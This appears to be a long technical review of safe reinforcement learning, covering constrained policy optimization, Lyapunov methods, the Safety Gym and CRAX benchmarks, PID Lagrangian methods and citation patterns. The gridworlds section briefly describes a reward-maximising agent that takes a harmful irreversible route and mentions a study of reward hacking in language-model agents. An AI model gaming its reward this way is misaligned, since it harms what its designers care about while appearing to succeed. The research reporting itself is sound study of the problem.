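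After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably, the policy controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy had, and the pendulum had never fallen. Researchers can calculate the true region of attraction in a simulation, and the agent's estimate lay inside it. This check was useful because Berkenkamp and colleagues had used narrower margins for model error than their theorem requires.

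However, they tested only one system, with two state variables, and compared the result only with the agent's starting policy, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary learning agent would have dropped the pendulum, or whether it would eventually have found a better policy. The results do show how much an agent can learn from little data if it has a model. Perkins and Barto's agents needed hundreds of trials to approach their best times, though on a different task.

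### Circles, apples and bombs

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that were far more complex than a pendulum. In their Circle task, the robot earns a reward for running along a wide circle but has to stay within a narrow strip that contains only part of the circle. Every step outside the strip has a cost of 1. The strip has no walls, so only the cost limit keeps the robot inside. In their Gather task, the robot earns 10 points for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches.

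The robots were a simple moving point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid whose state has 102 numbers. All three had the task of running in a circle, and the point and the ant also had the task of gathering apples. Achiam and colleagues trained the point with five random seeds and the other robots with ten. They compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region, and with TRPO, which ignores the costs. TRPO exceeded the cost limits, which confirmed that the best unconstrained behaviour was not feasible.

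CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five combinations of robot and task, and kept it almost exactly at the limit with the point robot. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy, but its costs overshot or undershot the limit during training. With the ant on the Circle task, the costs stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, then rose sharply when the ant learned to run.

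The settings of the primal-dual method make such a spike likely. The multiplier started at 0 and had a learning rate of 0.01, so an excess cost of 10 raised it by only 0.1 per update. If the right value for the ant was between 1 and 5, the multiplier would have needed 10 to 50 updates to reach it. Achiam and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.001, which did worse, but they report trying no higher rate. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its return.

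Most of these comparisons used the stricter cost that CPO constrains, which includes the predicted risk of soon entering an unsafe state. A policy that exceeds the limit on this measure may still satisfy the true cost limit, so the curves may exaggerate both methods' violations. In a separate test scored by true cost, CPO nearly satisfied the limit even without the risk term, and adding the term removed most of the remaining excess.

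CPO also needed some tuning. With the more complex robots, one standard setting for estimating costs made the algorithm overestimate how strongly its updates would affect the cost, so it took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried three values and chose a better one.

The last test replaced the constraint with a fixed penalty for the ant on the Circle task. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant pursued the reward and ran up very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. Abrupt changes like this are typical of fixed penalties, but the only other penalty tested was 50, so some value between 1 and 5 might have worked. A designer would have had to search for it, with a new training run for each value tried.

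Even a policy that respects its limit does some harm in these tasks. The point robot that gathers apples had a limit of 0.1 bombs per run. Each update used 50,000 steps of data, or about 3,300 runs of 15 steps, so an agent exactly at the limit touched more than 300 bombs between updates.

### Crossing a grid with obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested their 2018 method on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal on the opposite side. Each move uses 1 unit of fuel, and reaching the goal earns 1,000 points. The agent may pass through obstacles, but each one adds 1 to the safety cost. Each move has a 5% chance of ending in a random neighbouring square. The usual limit was five obstacles in a run of at most 200 steps, and the results are averages over 20 trials.

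In the first set of tests, the algorithms knew all the probabilities and only had to calculate a policy. Chow and colleagues varied the share of squares with obstacles from none to half. They compared two Lyapunov algorithms, safe policy iteration and safe value iteration, with four alternatives:

| Method | Did it stay within the limit? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Always | Good at every obstacle density |
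| Safe value iteration | Always | Nearly optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
| A separate limit for every step | Always | Hardly better than the cautious starting policy |
| A bound that covers all policies, from the 1998 work of Gábor and colleagues | Always | Hardly better than the cautious starting policy |
| Lagrangian method | Not with many obstacles | Nearly optimal in most cases |
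| Linear program | Always | Optimal |

Chow and colleagues attributed the Lagrangian method's failures to numerical problems. Another possible reason is that feasible and infeasible policies can have the same Lagrangian value when the Lagrange multiplier is set correctly.

The linear program gives the best answer, so the reason to use the Lyapunov algorithms on a known grid is speed. On a larger, 60 by 60 grid, the linear program took more than 9,500 seconds. Safe policy iteration took 60 rounds of about 25 seconds each, or 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration took 200 rounds, or 5,000 seconds. Such timings depend heavily on the software, and neither Lyapunov algorithm is certain to find the optimum.

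In the second set of tests, the agent did not know the probabilities and learned with neural networks. It saw either its own position or a picture of the whole grid, and the limit was either one obstacle or five. The Lyapunov agents learned good policies, and their return sometimes came close to that of agents that ignored the obstacles. The Lagrangian agents often earned less and broke the limit more often, and their results depended strongly on how training began.

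The theory requires a feasible baseline policy, but Chow and colleagues made the task harder by starting these agents with a random policy, so the early policies could break the limit. In the experiment, once an agent had found a feasible policy, all its later ones stayed feasible. For a real robot, the period before it finds a feasible policy may be the most dangerous part of training.

### Simulated runners and a robot in an office

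In 2019 Chow and colleagues tested the continuous-action version of their Lyapunov method on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. Three were Circle and Gather tasks from the CPO experiments. In the fourth, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah earned rewards for running, but each step at a speed above 1 added a cost of 1. The total cost was limited to 50 per 200-step run, so the robot could exceed that speed in about a quarter of its steps.

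The experiments combined the Lyapunov method with two standard learning algorithms: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which can reuse data from earlier policies, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current one. With either algorithm, the Lyapunov agents soon brought their costs below the limit, while the Lagrangian agents' costs kept fluctuating around it. DDPG usually learned faster, and PPO controlled costs more tightly. Correcting each action with a safety layer often worked better than adjusting the network's parameters.

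The returns were less uniform. With DDPG on the Circle task, the Lagrangian agent earned far more than the Lyapunov agents but broke the limit more often. With PPO on the same task, the methods did about equally well. With DDPG on the other three tasks, the Lagrangian agent earned much less than at least one of the Lyapunov agents.

In a more realistic task, a wheeled robot had to drive through an office to a goal it could not see at first. The robot sensed nearby obstacles with a laser scanner, and both its sensors and its movements were noisy. The safety cost depended on how fast the robot was moving when it hit something, so it could brush against a wall but not ram it. A trip counted as a success if the robot got to the goal before the total cost of its collisions reached the limit.

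The Lyapunov agents had the highest success rates in simulation and also did better than the others in a larger building with goals up to 15 metres away, although every method succeeded less often as the distance grew. But at the end of training, every agent's average cost was above the limit. Chow and colleagues blamed errors in the neural networks, the noise and a limit that was too strict. This is a serious exception to the near-constraint satisfaction they promised for every update, and it occurred on the task that most resembled real use.

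They then transferred a trained policy to a real Fetch robot, which drove 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. It avoided furniture and people, and when it found no clear path it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. This was the only test on a physical machine in the five papers. It showed that a policy trained in simulation can cope with a real office, but not that a robot can learn safely in one.

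### Same tasks, different limits

The results of these papers cannot be ranked against each other. Even when Chow and colleagues reused tasks from the CPO experiments, they changed the limits:

| Task | Cost limit in 2017 | Cost limit in 2019 with DDPG | Cost limit in 2019 with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Circle | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Point robot, Gather | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 10 | 5 |

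On the Gather tasks, the 2019 limits were 20 to 50 times looser than those from 2017. The point robot could touch four of the eight bombs on its map, whereas the earlier limit allowed one bomb in ten runs. Chow and colleagues also subtracted points from the reward for each bomb touched, which encouraged even agents without a constraint to avoid bombs. The published results don't show whether an agent that succeeded in 2019 would have passed the 2017 test.

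The rival methods varied as well. All three papers from Achiam and colleagues onwards used a Lagrangian method for comparison. In 2017 its multiplier started at zero and adjusted automatically. In the main learning tests of 2018, Chow and colleagues searched for the best multiplier in advance, and in 2019 they searched for the best starting value. Each time, the researchers who tuned the Lagrangian method had invented a competing one. The 2019 comparison with CPO replaced the published algorithm with a variant based on PPO and without the line search. This variant is identical to one of the methods that Chow and colleagues were proposing.

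Despite these differences, agents whose restrictions took effect at every step or update generally behaved better early in training than agents that were unrestricted or still adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. This held for pendulums, robot arms, running robots and grid worlds, with several learning algorithms, so it probably does not depend on one group's choice of task.

There is less evidence on worst cases. Only Perkins and Barto compared the worst single trials, where the restriction made a very large difference. Berkenkamp and colleagues reported no falls but made no comparison. The CPO and later Lyapunov papers plot averages over many runs, which would hardly show one disastrous run among thousands.

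Whether safety reduces final performance also remains unclear, partly because the studies measured different things. Perkins and Barto measured how much performance an agent loses when it is restricted at all. Later experiments compared Lagrangian methods with another way of enforcing the same limit, and which one earned more reward depended on the task and the learning algorithm.

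## What shared benchmarks changed

Until 2019, researchers who developed a method for safe learning chose their own tests for it. A shared benchmark gives everyone the same tasks and scoring rules. On the first large benchmark for safe exploration, constrained policy optimization (CPO) broke its cost limits in nearly every environment, while the older Lagrangian approach mostly kept to them. These findings overturned a published result.

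### A score the agent cannot see

Alignment researchers had their own test suite two years earlier. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, introduced nine small worlds, each on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It observes a reward, but the designers judge it by a second score, the performance function, which the agent never sees.

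In one world, a box blocks the way to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which tests language models in the same world, reports that pushing the box straight down into a corner, where it stays permanently, earns a reward of 45 but a performance score of 35. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and scores 43 on both. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the harmful route. Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem because the reward leaves out something the designers care about. A cost limit would help only if someone first specified the missing cost.

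Only one of the nine worlds concerns safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island, and if it enters the water it breaks and the run ends. The reward and the performance function are the same. At every step the agent also receives its distance to the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero even while it learns. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents for a million steps. Both found the way to the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could use the distance, so the experiment demonstrated the problem without testing a solution. Leike and colleagues mentioned CPO as one possible remedy.

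*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggested that specification problems should have priority, since an agent that becomes more robust also earns more reward, whereas an agent with a faulty reward has no reason to correct it. In the paper's island environment, robustness does earn the final policy more reward, but this does not prevent the loss of a hundred robots during training.

The gridworlds are still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them to language models as text. The prompts leave out the rewards and the safety rules, so that the models have to explore instead of repeating safe behaviour they have read about.

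### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues noted that DeepMind had designated only one gridworld for safe exploration, and they built Safety Gym for that problem alone. In it, a simulated robot must do a job on a cluttered floor without touching things it should avoid. The robot can be Point, which only turns and drives forwards or backwards; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs with three controls each. The job is to reach a marked spot (Goal), press the highlighted button among several (Button) or push a box to a marked spot (Push). After each success a new target appears, until the run ends at 1,000 steps.

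The clutter consists of forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no dangers, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task. Level 1 has some dangers and level 2 has many. That makes nine environments for debugging and 18 for measuring safety. The layout changes at random before every run, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route.

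The cost is separate from the reward and is 1 for every step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the limit on total cost. Ray and colleagues set it at 25 per run, so the robot may be in unsafe contact for up to 2.5% of its steps on average.

They recommended three measures:

- the final policy's average return per run
- the final policy's average cost per run
- the cost rate, which is the total cost of the whole training divided by the number of steps

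A policy that exceeds the limit ranks below every policy that meets it, regardless of return. Among policies that meet the limit, one is better than another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

In the CPO and Lyapunov papers, researchers had compared cost curves by eye. The cost rate is a single number that includes every unsafe step in training. Ray and colleagues conceded that it cannot distinguish a steady cost from wild swings with the same average. The standard is also lenient compared with DeepMind's island environment, where a single step into the water counted as a failure. A training run meets the target if its cost rate is at most 0.025, or 25 unsafe steps per 1,000. The Point robot trains for ten million steps, so it can take 250,000 unsafe steps and still pass.

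### The case for one formalism

Ray and colleagues released the benchmark with a proposal to make constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration. Without arguing for any particular algorithm, they said that a designer should specify safety separately from the task, as safety engineers do when they list the conditions that lead to harm and keep the system away from them. A fixed penalty in the reward mixes the two, and even if it happens to produce a safe final policy, it does not ensure safety during training.

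Ray and colleagues also rejected several other definitions of safety. Some researchers call an agent safe if its return varies little or never falls below a minimum, but a low return can mean either that the agent did the job badly or that it did harm. Others require that the agent can always undo its actions, which also rules out good actions that are irreversible. In multi-objective learning, the designer keeps several scores without setting limits on them. Ray and colleagues objected that there is usually a point beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. The cost limit marks that point, and multi-objective learning has no standard equivalent.

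The proposal caught on, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls a limit on expected total cost the most widely adopted approach in the field. Lyapunov methods fitted this standard less well. Perkins and Barto needed a system's equations of motion, which Safety Gym does not give to the agent, and Ray and colleagues did not test the Lyapunov methods of Chow and colleagues. Control engineers made a benchmark that suited them better, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021). It supplies the equations in symbolic form, together with constraints and repeatable disturbances, so that methods from control theory and reinforcement learning can be tested in the same way. Angela Schoellig, who helped make it, had also worked on the Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

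### The older method comes out ahead

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, and with unconstrained TRPO and PPO. They trained each algorithm three times in each of the 18 environments. In the table, unconstrained PPO's scores are set to 1, and "violation" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
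|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO's final policies exceeded the cost limit by 59% of the amount that an agent ignoring costs did, compared with about 2% for the Lagrangian methods. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as the Lagrangian methods, but under the ranking rules this does not make up for breaking the limit. Ray and colleagues called the result surprising and acknowledged that it contradicted the CPO paper. Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers, so the result can't be explained by a rival neglecting to tune CPO.

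The averages hide large differences between the robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return and nearly kept to the limit. With Doggo, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing, so these agents were safe mainly because they achieved so little. CPO's violations with Doggo were slightly larger than those of unconstrained PPO. Unconstrained agents learned to walk and do the tasks, but no method trained them to do so safely.

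Ray and colleagues' set-up may have put CPO at a disadvantage. They left out the network that predicts unsafe states, which had given CPO a safety margin in 2017. They also tuned all the algorithms by hand and warned that the results might not show any of them at its best. But CPO had nearly met its limit without the predictor in one of the 2017 tests, so leaving it out is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

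### Where the proof stopped applying

CPO has a proven bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit after each update. Ray and colleagues blamed "approximation errors" for CPO's failure and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) concluded that the error lay in the surrogate cost itself, which CPO constrains in place of the true cost, because the surrogate apparently stayed within the limit.

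This diagnosis helps identify which assumptions failed. The proof assumes that the agent solves each update exactly, but CPO uses linear approximations. If the surrogate still met its limit, those approximations were probably not the main problem. The proof also assumes exact expected costs. With Point and Car, each update used 30,000 steps, which is only 30 runs, each in a different layout. The 2017 CPO experiments used between 50 and about 3,300 runs per update. The proof also applies to discounted costs, while Safety Gym adds up costs over 1,000 steps without discounting.

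The experiments therefore do not refute the theorem. Its bound is so loose at the usual settings that it would have permitted violations of this size even if all the assumptions had held. The experiments did contradict the expectation that CPO would do much better in practice than its bound.

The Lagrangian methods also rely on noisy estimates. One likely reason they still succeed is that they carry their multiplier over from one update to the next, while CPO calculates a new one each time. Suppose the surrogate always underestimates the cost by 15. CPO aims for a cost of 25 and gets 40. At the next update it measures 40, aims for 25 again and gets 40 again. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier as long as the measured cost stays above 25, so the penalty eventually becomes large enough to offset the error.

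### Steadying the price of cost

Achiam wrote that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and inspired work in a different direction. That work sought to repair the Lagrangian method, in which costs swing above and below the limit during training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treated the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat.

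The usual multiplier adds up all past excesses over the limit, which control engineers call integral control. Such a penalty reaches its peak just when the cost has come back down to the limit, which keeps the swings going. Stooke and colleagues added two terms from PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard engineering technique:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, and I is the running total of the excesses, which never goes below zero. The last term, ∂, is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants K weight these terms. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

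Suppose the cost exceeds its limit by 20, then 10, then 0 in three successive updates, and K_I = 0.01. The integral term alone gives multipliers of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, so the penalty is still at its highest when the violation has ended. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.05 changes them to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, so the penalty is highest when the violation is largest. The derivative term acts even earlier, raising the penalty while the cost is climbing towards the limit.

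A short calculation shows why the proportional term calms the swings. Take a policy with a single parameter x, a loss f that the agent wants to minimise and an excess cost g that should be zero. The Lagrangian method changes x at the rate −f′ − λg′ and λ at the rate αg. Differentiating the rate of x with respect to time and inserting the rate of λ gives

ẍ + (f″ + λg″)ẋ + αgg′ = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x towards the limit, and the bracket acts as friction. John Platt and Alan Barr had analysed these oscillations in 1988. A proportional term of strength β adds βg′² to the bracket. Because βg′² is never negative, it can only add friction.

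With the ordinary method, costs oscillated or overshot in most Safety Gym environments. A higher K_I reduced the swings, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent's returns fell. In one Doggo environment, adding the proportional term kept costs steady for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to 0.1. Designers there could misjudge K_I by a factor of several hundred without much harm.

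Doggo could now complete its tasks within a cost limit, which the Lagrangian agents of 2019 had barely managed. But Stooke and colleagues raised the limit from 25 to 50 in one environment and to as much as 200 in another. A limit of 200 allows the robot to spend a fifth of its time in unsafe contact. They also gave their policy network a memory and scored training by adding up only the costs above the limit, a measure that Ray and colleagues had argued against. Researchers were using the same tasks, but not yet the same limits or scoring.

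In a less favourable outside test, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (*Saute RL*, 2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian method on their tasks, even after considerable tuning.

### Which methods lead in 2026

The software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator was not updated after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark at Peking University and added new robots, speed limits, camera images and multi-agent tasks. They analysed 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them shaking, so new scores are not strictly comparable with those of 2019.

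Tomilin and colleagues moved the simulation onto graphics processors in 2026, which made it 25 to 180 times faster at its peak. Their benchmark, CRAX, has eight tasks at three levels. In one new task a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, and in another a spider-like robot must walk with some of its legs off the ground. Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, again with a cost limit of 25. For each algorithm, the table shows the number of environments, out of 24, in which its final policy stayed within the limit, and the number in which it earned the highest return of all the safe policies.

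| Method | How it treats costs | Safe | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the agent breaks the limit | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region with a cost constraint | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, otherwise cuts cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID | Lagrange multiplier with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | Subtracts costs from the reward | 12 | 1 |
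| Sauté | Shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores them | 3 | 2 |

No method was best at both meeting the limit and earning reward. The plain Lagrangian method met the limit most reliably, as in 2019, but rarely earned much reward. P3O and FOCOPS earned the most while staying safe. CPO was not tested, but FOCOPS is closely related to it. According to Ji and colleagues, FOCOPS solves a constrained trust-region problem directly with a primal-dual approach and then fits the policy network to the solution, whereas CPO relies on approximations that can lead to bad updates. Keith Ross, one of the inventors of FOCOPS, had already worked on constrained decision processes in the 1980s.

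The ranking of the methods can change with a setting unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one general PPO setting on the block-pushing task, the rewards of P3O and both Lagrangian methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. Results also vary between training runs. The margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three seeds, the number used in 2019, and 22% with five. Single results from the Safety Gym paper are therefore uncertain. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is more trustworthy because it is very large and is based on 54 training runs per method.

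### Close to zero on one task

The CRAX table describes final policies and counts a policy as safe if it has a cost of up to 25 per run. It does not show whether any method meets the stricter standard of avoiding nearly all harm during training. Sootla and colleagues' Sauté agent came close on one task, in which a car drives to a series of goals. Its average cost in the training data was 0.22, and at least 99% of its runs had no cost. Average costs were 13.7 for the PID method, 16.7 for an ordinary Lagrangian method and 16.8 for CPO, with similar task scores. This success did not carry over to CRAX, where the version of Sauté based on PPO kept within the limit in only six of 24 environments.

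Ray and colleagues had given a reason to expect such difficulties. An algorithm that learns only from the current policy's experience has to keep having accidents to learn about them. They therefore recommended methods that reuse old data or learn a model of the environment, in which an agent can simulate a dangerous action instead of taking it. *SafeDreamer* (2023) takes the second approach and reports tests on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but with different camera views and a modified description of the robot's state. Tomilin and colleagues left model-based methods out of CRAX, so there is still no comparison on equal terms with the methods in the table. Camera input is a further obstacle, since in five of the eight CRAX tasks no method learned anything useful from images, even without a constraint.

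### What the benchmarks leave out

When OpenAI announced Safety Gym, it hoped that developers would one day measure the safety of their systems as routinely as their accuracy, and that governments might base standards on such measurements. Achiam was more sceptical in a 2021 thesis, arguing that Safety Gym can show whether a learning algorithm is well designed but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because its simulated dangers only crudely represent those that robots face and do not resemble those in other fields.

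Safety engineers assess a risk by how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it is, but Safety Gym's combined cost is 1 for any unsafe step, whether the robot has rolled into a painted circle or hit a moving object. An agent can therefore meet the limit by replacing many mild contacts with fewer serious ones. CRAX grades some of its costs, for example by how far a robot's foot enters a forbidden zone, but Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that they too evaluate safety only through expected totals.

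Achiam's broader complaint was that AI safety researchers mostly do not know how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers work. Those engineers analyse hazards before they build anything, review safety at every major decision and look for dangers that arise between components as well as within them. Constrained reinforcement learning shares their use of explicit safety requirements, but it does not include the analysis designers need to decide what those requirements should be. Achiam gave the example of an AI system that answers medical questions, arguing that even the best constrained algorithm will not make its advice reliable unless someone has first collected correct medical data and worked out how to score the answers.

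## What the reference lists show

Between 2016 and 2019 several groups brought constraints and Lyapunov functions into deep reinforcement learning. Some works in their reference lists matter far more to their papers than others, so this section distinguishes three grades of use. Authors *name* an earlier work if they could drop the mention without changing anything else. They use it as a *framework* if they state their problem in its terms. They *extend* it if one of their proofs or algorithms builds on a particular result in it.

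The table applies these grades to six later works and three older ones: Altman's writings on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), the risk-limiting algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki, and the Lyapunov method of Perkins and Barto.

| Later work | Altman, 1998 and 1999 | Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005 | Perkins and Barto, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
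| Achiam and colleagues, 2017 | Framework | Not cited | Not cited |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | Not cited | Named | Named |
| Chow and colleagues, 2018 | Extended | Named | Named |
| Chow and colleagues, 2019 | Framework | Named | Named |
| Ray and colleagues, 2019 | Framework | Not cited | Not cited |

Altman's work leads by a wide margin, although the four papers that use it come from only two groups. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the constrained policy optimization (CPO) paper and the Safety Gym paper, and all four people who wrote the 2018 Lyapunov paper also worked on its 2019 successor.

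Only one entry in the table is marked "extended", and it was a close call. In 2018 Chow and colleagues cited four theorems from Altman's book by number. One is that if any policy is feasible, some stationary policy is optimal. Two justify the Lagrangian method, and the fourth turns the problem into a linear program. Chow and colleagues programmed both methods to compare them with their own. Their main theorem gives the best stationary policy, and it takes Altman's result to show that this policy is the best of all. In 2019 the same group switched to discounted costs and cited a different theorem from the book to match, which suggests they weren't citing it merely out of courtesy.

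Achiam and colleagues cite Altman's book as a whole, for the definition of a CMDP and for the fact that stationary policies suffice. Their guarantee on costs doesn't depend on that fact, so the book supplies their framework but no part of their proof. Their entry for the book wrongly includes a journal's ISSN and the DOI of a 1996 journal article. Ray and colleagues repeat the mistake two years later, so the entry probably came from Achiam's own reference files. Chow's group also repeats an error, listing a textbook as "Noninear systems" in both of its papers. Such errors show how authors reuse references, but they don't show that anyone cited a book without reading it.

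The empty cells also need careful interpretation. Berkenkamp and colleagues do not cite Altman, and they mention constraints on expected costs only when they describe CPO. Yet their own algorithm uses a Lagrangian penalty, with the multiplier fixed at 1, and they cite nobody for it. Lagrange multipliers are so standard in mathematics that few authors would think to credit anyone for them.

Amodei and colleagues cite none of the three older works in their 2016 agenda for AI safety, but they describe a method that keeps separate functions for safety and performance and tries to satisfy constraints on the safety function with high probability. Their source is a 2016 robotics paper by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, not the operations research literature. DeepMind's gridworlds paper, published a year later, mentions CPO, and the CPO paper cites Altman.

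### Two separate lines in 2002

The constrained approach and the Lyapunov approach began separately. Perkins and Barto cite no work on CMDPs, although Altman's book was three years old and Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári had presented a learning algorithm for constrained problems in 1998. Perkins and Barto wanted to know that "safety constraints will not be violated", but they expressed such constraints as control engineers do, as sets of states that the system must reach or never leave.

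Perkins and Barto instead placed their work in the tradition of Rudolf Kalman and John Bertram, who observed in 1960 that a system can usually descend on a given Lyapunov function in more than one way, and that designers can use this freedom to pursue a secondary goal. They saw the main novelty of their work as applying this idea to learning systems, whose behaviour nobody can fully trust. They also thanked Sascha Engelbrecht, a former postdoc in their laboratory, for starting this line of research.

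Among their plans for future work is one that Chow's group in effect carried out sixteen years later. For random systems, Perkins and Barto had required that the Lyapunov function L fall by a fixed amount with at least some minimum probability. They called this condition somewhat atypical and pointed to alternatives from the theory of random processes. One was the supermartingale property, which requires only that the expected value of L at the next state be no higher than its present value:

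E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s).

They proposed to develop versions of such conditions for learning agents. Chow and colleagues' 2018 condition is this inequality with the cost of the step added to the left side. Since costs are never negative, any function that satisfies their condition also has the supermartingale property.

Chow and colleagues do not mention the earlier proposal and describe Perkins and Barto's work only as a way to guarantee stability. They may well have arrived at the condition independently. For Lyapunov functions in general, they cite a textbook on nonlinear control and Michael Neely's monograph on communication and queueing networks, where conditions on the average change of a function are common. The table therefore records "named" for a case where the later work did what the earlier authors had hoped for. A grade based on citations cannot distinguish work that built on an earlier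 proposal from work that solved the same problem independently.

### Who did what first

In *Robust reinforcement learning in motion planning* (1994), Satinder Singh, Barto, Roderic Grupen and Christopher Connolly let an agent steer a robot by mixing two Lyapunov functions. Perkins and Barto cite this work and call it "quite similar to ours", though Chow and colleagues write that Perkins and Barto were the first to study Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning.

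They also explain why it did not settle the matter. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the functions L₁ and L₂, the directions in which each rises fastest. The robot moves in the direction −(αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂), and the agent chooses α between 0 and 1. The first function then changes at the rate

−α|g₁|² − (1 − α) g₁·g₂.

If the two gradients are opposed enough, g₁·g₂ is so negative that L₁ rises. An agent that keeps changing α could lower one function while raising the other, then do the reverse, and never reach the goal. In the 1994 robot problem every mixture happened to avoid collisions, but in general a mixture keeps neither function's guarantees. Perkins and Barto therefore gave the first general method that Chow and colleagues could have cited, though not the first use. The mistake shifts the date by eight years but hardly changes who deserves the credit, since Barto co-wrote both papers.

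In 2019, Chow and colleagues no longer made the claim. They cited Perkins and Barto alongside a 2014 paper by Aleksandra Faust and others, and Faust had by then joined the group as a co-author. A 2014 paper cannot correct a claim about 2002, so the change may reflect only a shorter summary and a new colleague's knowledge of the literature.

Other slips matter more, because they make earlier methods look weaker than they were:

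- Berkenkamp and colleagues summarise Perkins and Barto's agent as one that "learns to switch between several safe policies", and object that it is unclear how to find such policies. Designing them with a Lyapunov function is the main subject of the 2002 paper. The objection is fair only for systems with unknown dynamics.
- They also list Geibel and Wysotzki among researchers whose methods all require an accurate probabilistic model. Geibel and Wysotzki presented their algorithm as model-free, meaning that it learns from experience without such a model.
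- Chow and colleagues complain that earlier Lyapunov functions were hand-crafted, and include Berkenkamp's among them. Berkenkamp and colleagues did assume a given function in their theory, but in their experiment they used a value function that the computer had worked out. Chow's own Lyapunov function is likewise an expected future total.

Chow and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper by Jason Lee and others, *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points*, to support their claim that Lagrangian methods are numerically unstable. That paper concerns ordinary minimisation, where an algorithm might get stuck at a saddle point. In a Lagrangian problem the saddle point is the solution, so the paper is poor evidence for the claim. The claim is still reasonable, since costs oscillate under simple Lagrangian methods.

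Chow's 2018 reference list leaves Csaba Szepesvári's name off the 1998 paper, even though Chow's group reimplemented that paper's method for comparison. None of the six later works cites Borkar's 2005 proof that an actor-critic algorithm with an adjustable multiplier converges. Achiam and colleagues credit convergence results of this kind to a 2015 paper by Chow and others, which dealt with limits on risk. Omitting Borkar's proof matters more than who first used a Lyapunov function, because every later comparison includes some Lagrangian method.

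### Surveys that stood in for the originals

Later researchers could have learned about the older work from two surveys: *Safe exploration techniques for reinforcement learning* (2014), by Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Javier García and Fernando Fernández. Amodei and colleagues refer readers to both instead of reviewing the field in detail. Ray and colleagues also refer readers to both for the history, explaining that they wanted to focus on methods that use deep neural networks. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite both when noting that several definitions of safety exist, and Achiam and colleagues cite the 2015 survey.

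Chow's 2018 and 2019 papers cite Geibel and Wysotzki as well as Perkins and Barto, but neither survey. Of the four works that cite a survey, only Berkenkamp's cites either pair. If researchers had found the older papers mainly through the surveys, works that cite a survey should cite the older papers more often than works that don't. Six works by overlapping groups of authors are too few for statistics, but they suggest that a survey often replaced the originals in a reference list.

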